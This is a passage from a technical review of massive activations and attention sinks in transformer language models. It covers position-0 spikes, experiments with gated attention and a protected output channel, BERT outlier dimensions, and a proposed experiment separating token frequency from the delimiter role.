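where $\tilde h$ is the normalized hidden state, with length $\sqrt d$, and $\theta$ is its angle to a trigger direction $s$ of length 1. The factor $\lambda_k$ is very large for a few coordinates. Doubling the cosine quadruples the output, so a token that points towards $s$ gets enormous values while most tokens get almost none. The spike coordinates share nearly the same trigger direction, which explains why they become large together.

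The first token reaches this direction easily because each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token therefore gives itself a weight of 1 in every head. The attention block then applies the same linear map to it regardless of which tokens follow, and training can shape that map to turn almost any first token towards $s$.

To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every item in the vocabulary at position 0.

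| Model | Vocabulary items | Items that spike when placed first | Items that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 113 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 2,477 |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 106 |

The same tokens rarely spike later in a text, and those that spike at position 0 include both the most common tokens and very rare ones. This is strong evidence against input frequency as the trigger at position 0. The tokens that don't spike there are mostly rare characters whose embeddings stayed close to their initial random values. A token seems to need a minimum of training before it can spike, but beyond that its frequency makes little difference.

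Frequency could still affect the size of the spike, which these counts don't measure. In Delisle and Tan's results for Pythia-1.4B, common tokens at the first position tended to have smaller components along the dominant direction. This suggests that frequency does affect the spike's size, but in the opposite way from what a simple frequency account predicts.

Full stops and line breaks reach the trigger direction through a different mechanism. Their embeddings align closely with the scaling factors of the early normalization layers, so they are unusually large after normalization. As a result, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in many heads, much as the first token must. Frequent training updates could help an embedding develop this alignment, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues did not test whether equally common words also develop it.

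Normalization then makes the spike dominate the hidden state. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 2,600 and the rest about 0.2. After RMSNorm without scaling factors, the large coordinate is about 64 and the others are about 0.005. Almost nothing specific to the token remains, so every spike token has almost the same key, and a head can learn queries that match it. This may also be why GPT-2's first tokens look so similar in Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements.

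Not every model follows this pattern. Chen and colleagues saw a sharp early jump followed by a plateau in Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, but a more gradual increase with depth in Gemma and Qwen3.5.

### Changing the architecture and keeping the text

If attention heads use sinks to control their output, a direct control should make sinks unnecessary. A gate provides one. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the gate for head $h$ as

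$$g_h(x) = \sigma(xW_h^g), \qquad o_h \leftarrow g_h(x)\,o_h$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which returns a number between 0 and 1, and $W_h^g$ is a learned projection. The softmax stays as it was, but the head can now reduce its output without attending to a sink.

*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found that such gates greatly reduced both attention to the first token and massive activations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that in those experiments, a separate gate for each head reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations but left 30.1% of the attention on the first token, so sinks can persist without massive activations.

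Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested gates and other changes in Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. They trained each model in the table on 100 billion tokens from the same dataset. The sink ratio is roughly the share of heads that direct much of their attention to a sink.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
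| Bounded function (DynamicTanh) instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each head, based on the hidden state | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One gate for all heads, based on the hidden state | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Gate based on the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Gate for each head, independent of the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

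Adding a gate to each attention head cut the largest activation by 95% and left perplexity unchanged. Token frequencies in the training text stayed the same, so this comparison is cleaner than the one between RoBERTa with and without positional embeddings. Like the optimizer experiments, it shows that a model can train on text with skewed token frequencies without developing extreme values.

The gate based on the token's embedding can distinguish tokens, so it could adjust for how common each one is, but it removed only about half the spike. The gate based on the hidden state can also respond to context. Large activations in an ordinary model therefore seem to provide control that depends on context, which information about the token alone cannot replace.

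The last row is hard to reconcile with any theory in which spikes exist only to create sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues ignored predictions at early positions, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% but the largest activation rose tenfold. They see the usual combination of spikes and sinks as a by-product of pre-LN normalization. A spike is a convenient marker for a sink in that design, and models with other kinds of normalization use other markers.

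### A separate channel for the output

If massive activations are only a by-product, a different architecture might remove the need for them. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested one version of this idea. An ordinary transformer uses its hidden state both as working memory and as the vector from which it makes its prediction. Every layer can change the hidden state, so a model might use massive activations to keep some of the information there stable.

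Vemula separated the two functions. Each layer can write to and erase from a scratch vector $D$, but can only add to a protected vector $C$:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\,P(D_\ell)$$

The gate $c_\ell$ controls how much the layer adds, and $P$ is a learned map. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. The table compares 290-million-parameter models that reached about the same loss. The outlier ratio is the largest average magnitude of any coordinate divided by the median across coordinates. Start concentration is the main outlier's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

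| Model | Outlier ratio | Share of layers with the same top outlier | Start concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 28.3 | 92% | 1.01 |
| Standard, with queries and keys normalized | 6.8 | 50% | 0.13 |
| Protected vector | 7.0 | 58% | 3.36 |
| Protected vector, stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 96% | 4.69 |

An outlier appeared in the protected vector, concentrated at the start token. Discouraging additions to the vector made the outlier slightly smaller but more persistent and more concentrated. Vemula concludes that massive activations are probably functional, because the model rebuilds them in whichever vector it uses for its predictions.

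The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The protected vector receives its content from the scratch vector, and the map $P$ starts as the identity, which copies each coordinate unchanged. The main outlier is at coordinate 22 in both vectors, so the protected vector may have inherited it. The protected vector's outlier ratio is also almost the same as that of the model with normalized queries and keys, which Vemula treats as successful suppression. The standard transformer's outlier was no larger at the start token than elsewhere, so it was not a typical massive activation.

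The test therefore provides little evidence about whether these values are necessary. It also doesn't directly measure the effect of token frequency, because all the models were trained on the same corpus. The gating experiments are better evidence that another mechanism can replace the extreme values, because models lost most of them without performing worse.

### Outliers and vertical attention in BERT

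BERT also has attention sinks, often at CLS, SEP and punctuation marks. In a grid of a head's attention weights, with one row for each attending token and one column for each token that receives attention, a sink appears as a vertical stripe.

Puccetti and colleagues compared the stripes with and without outliers 308 and 381. For one example from MNLI, the stripes in the tenth layer disappeared when they removed both outliers. They then ran 1,500 WikiText-2 sequences through the full model and calculated the average attention that each token $j$ receives from the $n$ tokens in its sequence:

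$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

In many heads, this average correlated with the token's value at the outlier coordinates, and the mean correlation was much higher than for random coordinates. For coordinate 308, the correlation was high from the second layer and fell in the last layers. For coordinate 381, it rose around layers 4 and 5 and vanished in the last layer. These trends resemble those for token frequency. Without special tokens, the general pattern remained but varied more between heads.

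They present the result as an extension of the frequency account, in which frequent tokens have large outlier values and therefore attract attention. The result fits the attention account at least as well. If BERT needs attention sinks and uses CLS, SEP and punctuation as sinks, the outlier values will be larger at those tokens and will correlate with frequency simply because those tokens are common. Removing the outliers shows that BERT's attention depends on them, but it cannot show why they formed.

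Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that special tokens might matter because of their role rather than their frequency, and leave the question open. They also suggest that removing outliers harms the model by preventing it from focusing on special tokens.

A result from Luo and colleagues is compatible with that suggestion. They set the outliers to zero in a layer's finished hidden states and trained a simple classifier on the altered vectors, which no later layer had to use. Accuracy on film reviews changed from 85.9% to 85.4% for BERT and from 88.4% to 88.7% for RoBERTa. The outliers therefore seem to contain little that a classifier needs, although removing them inside the network does great damage. We would expect this if their main effect is to direct attention in later layers.

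A dimension that marks attention sinks should be large at only a few tokens, but Luo and colleagues found the same coordinate at the extreme in nearly all of BERT's hidden states. Queries might respond to the difference between a sink's value and the value most tokens share, but that does not explain why the shared value is so large.

### Separating frequency from availability

A good attention sink must be available in nearly every context and should carry little information that the model needs. Delimiters are also frequent, so studies of ordinary text rarely separate the three properties. The results for Llama 2 7B separate them better than most.

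| Token | Common in text | Available to most later tokens | Carries little meaning | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary word, placed first | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Yes |
| First full stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Later full stops | Yes | Less often | Yes | Usually not |
| "the" in mid-sentence | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually not |

All full stops have the same frequency in the training data, but usually only the first one in a passage has a massive activation, so frequency cannot determine which full stops have one. A token does not have to lack meaning either, because ordinary words have massive activations when they come first. Availability fits these cases best, though it does not explain why a massive activation occurs on a full stop rather than on "the".

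Frequency may still influence which tokens can become sinks. If tokens occurred independently with the frequencies in the Zipf table, the most common one would appear in more than 99.9% of 100-token passages, the tenth most common in about 60% and the hundredth in 9%. Apart from the first token and special tokens, only a handful of words and punctuation marks are common enough to appear in almost every passage. On this view, the way attention works creates the need for a sink, and the token distribution limits which tokens can serve as one.

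This would also explain why making SEP ten times rarer did not weaken BERT's dependence on its main outlier, since each sequence still contained a SEP that could act as an attention sink.

Researchers could separate the effect of being a delimiter from the effect of being frequent by adding two invented tokens to the pretraining text. The first would mark the end of every sentence in 1% of documents, making it a delimiter that is rare overall but always available in those documents. The second would appear at random places in all documents as often as full stops do, making it common and meaningless but not a delimiter. Large activations at only the first token would favour the delimiter role over frequency as the cause, and large activations at only the second would favour frequency. The researchers would have to keep both tokens away from position 0, where almost any token produces large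 activations.

The attention account explains little about outliers in the last layer. No later attention block reads that layer's output, so a marker for sinks would have no use there, and in Llama 2 7B the massive activations have mostly disappeared by then. Macocco and colleagues also found their final-layer outliers at the end of 100-word passages, far from the first token. A decoder with gated attention could lose its massive activations and keep these outliers, since it would still have to predict common tokens. Counting the final-layer outliers in existing gated models would test this.
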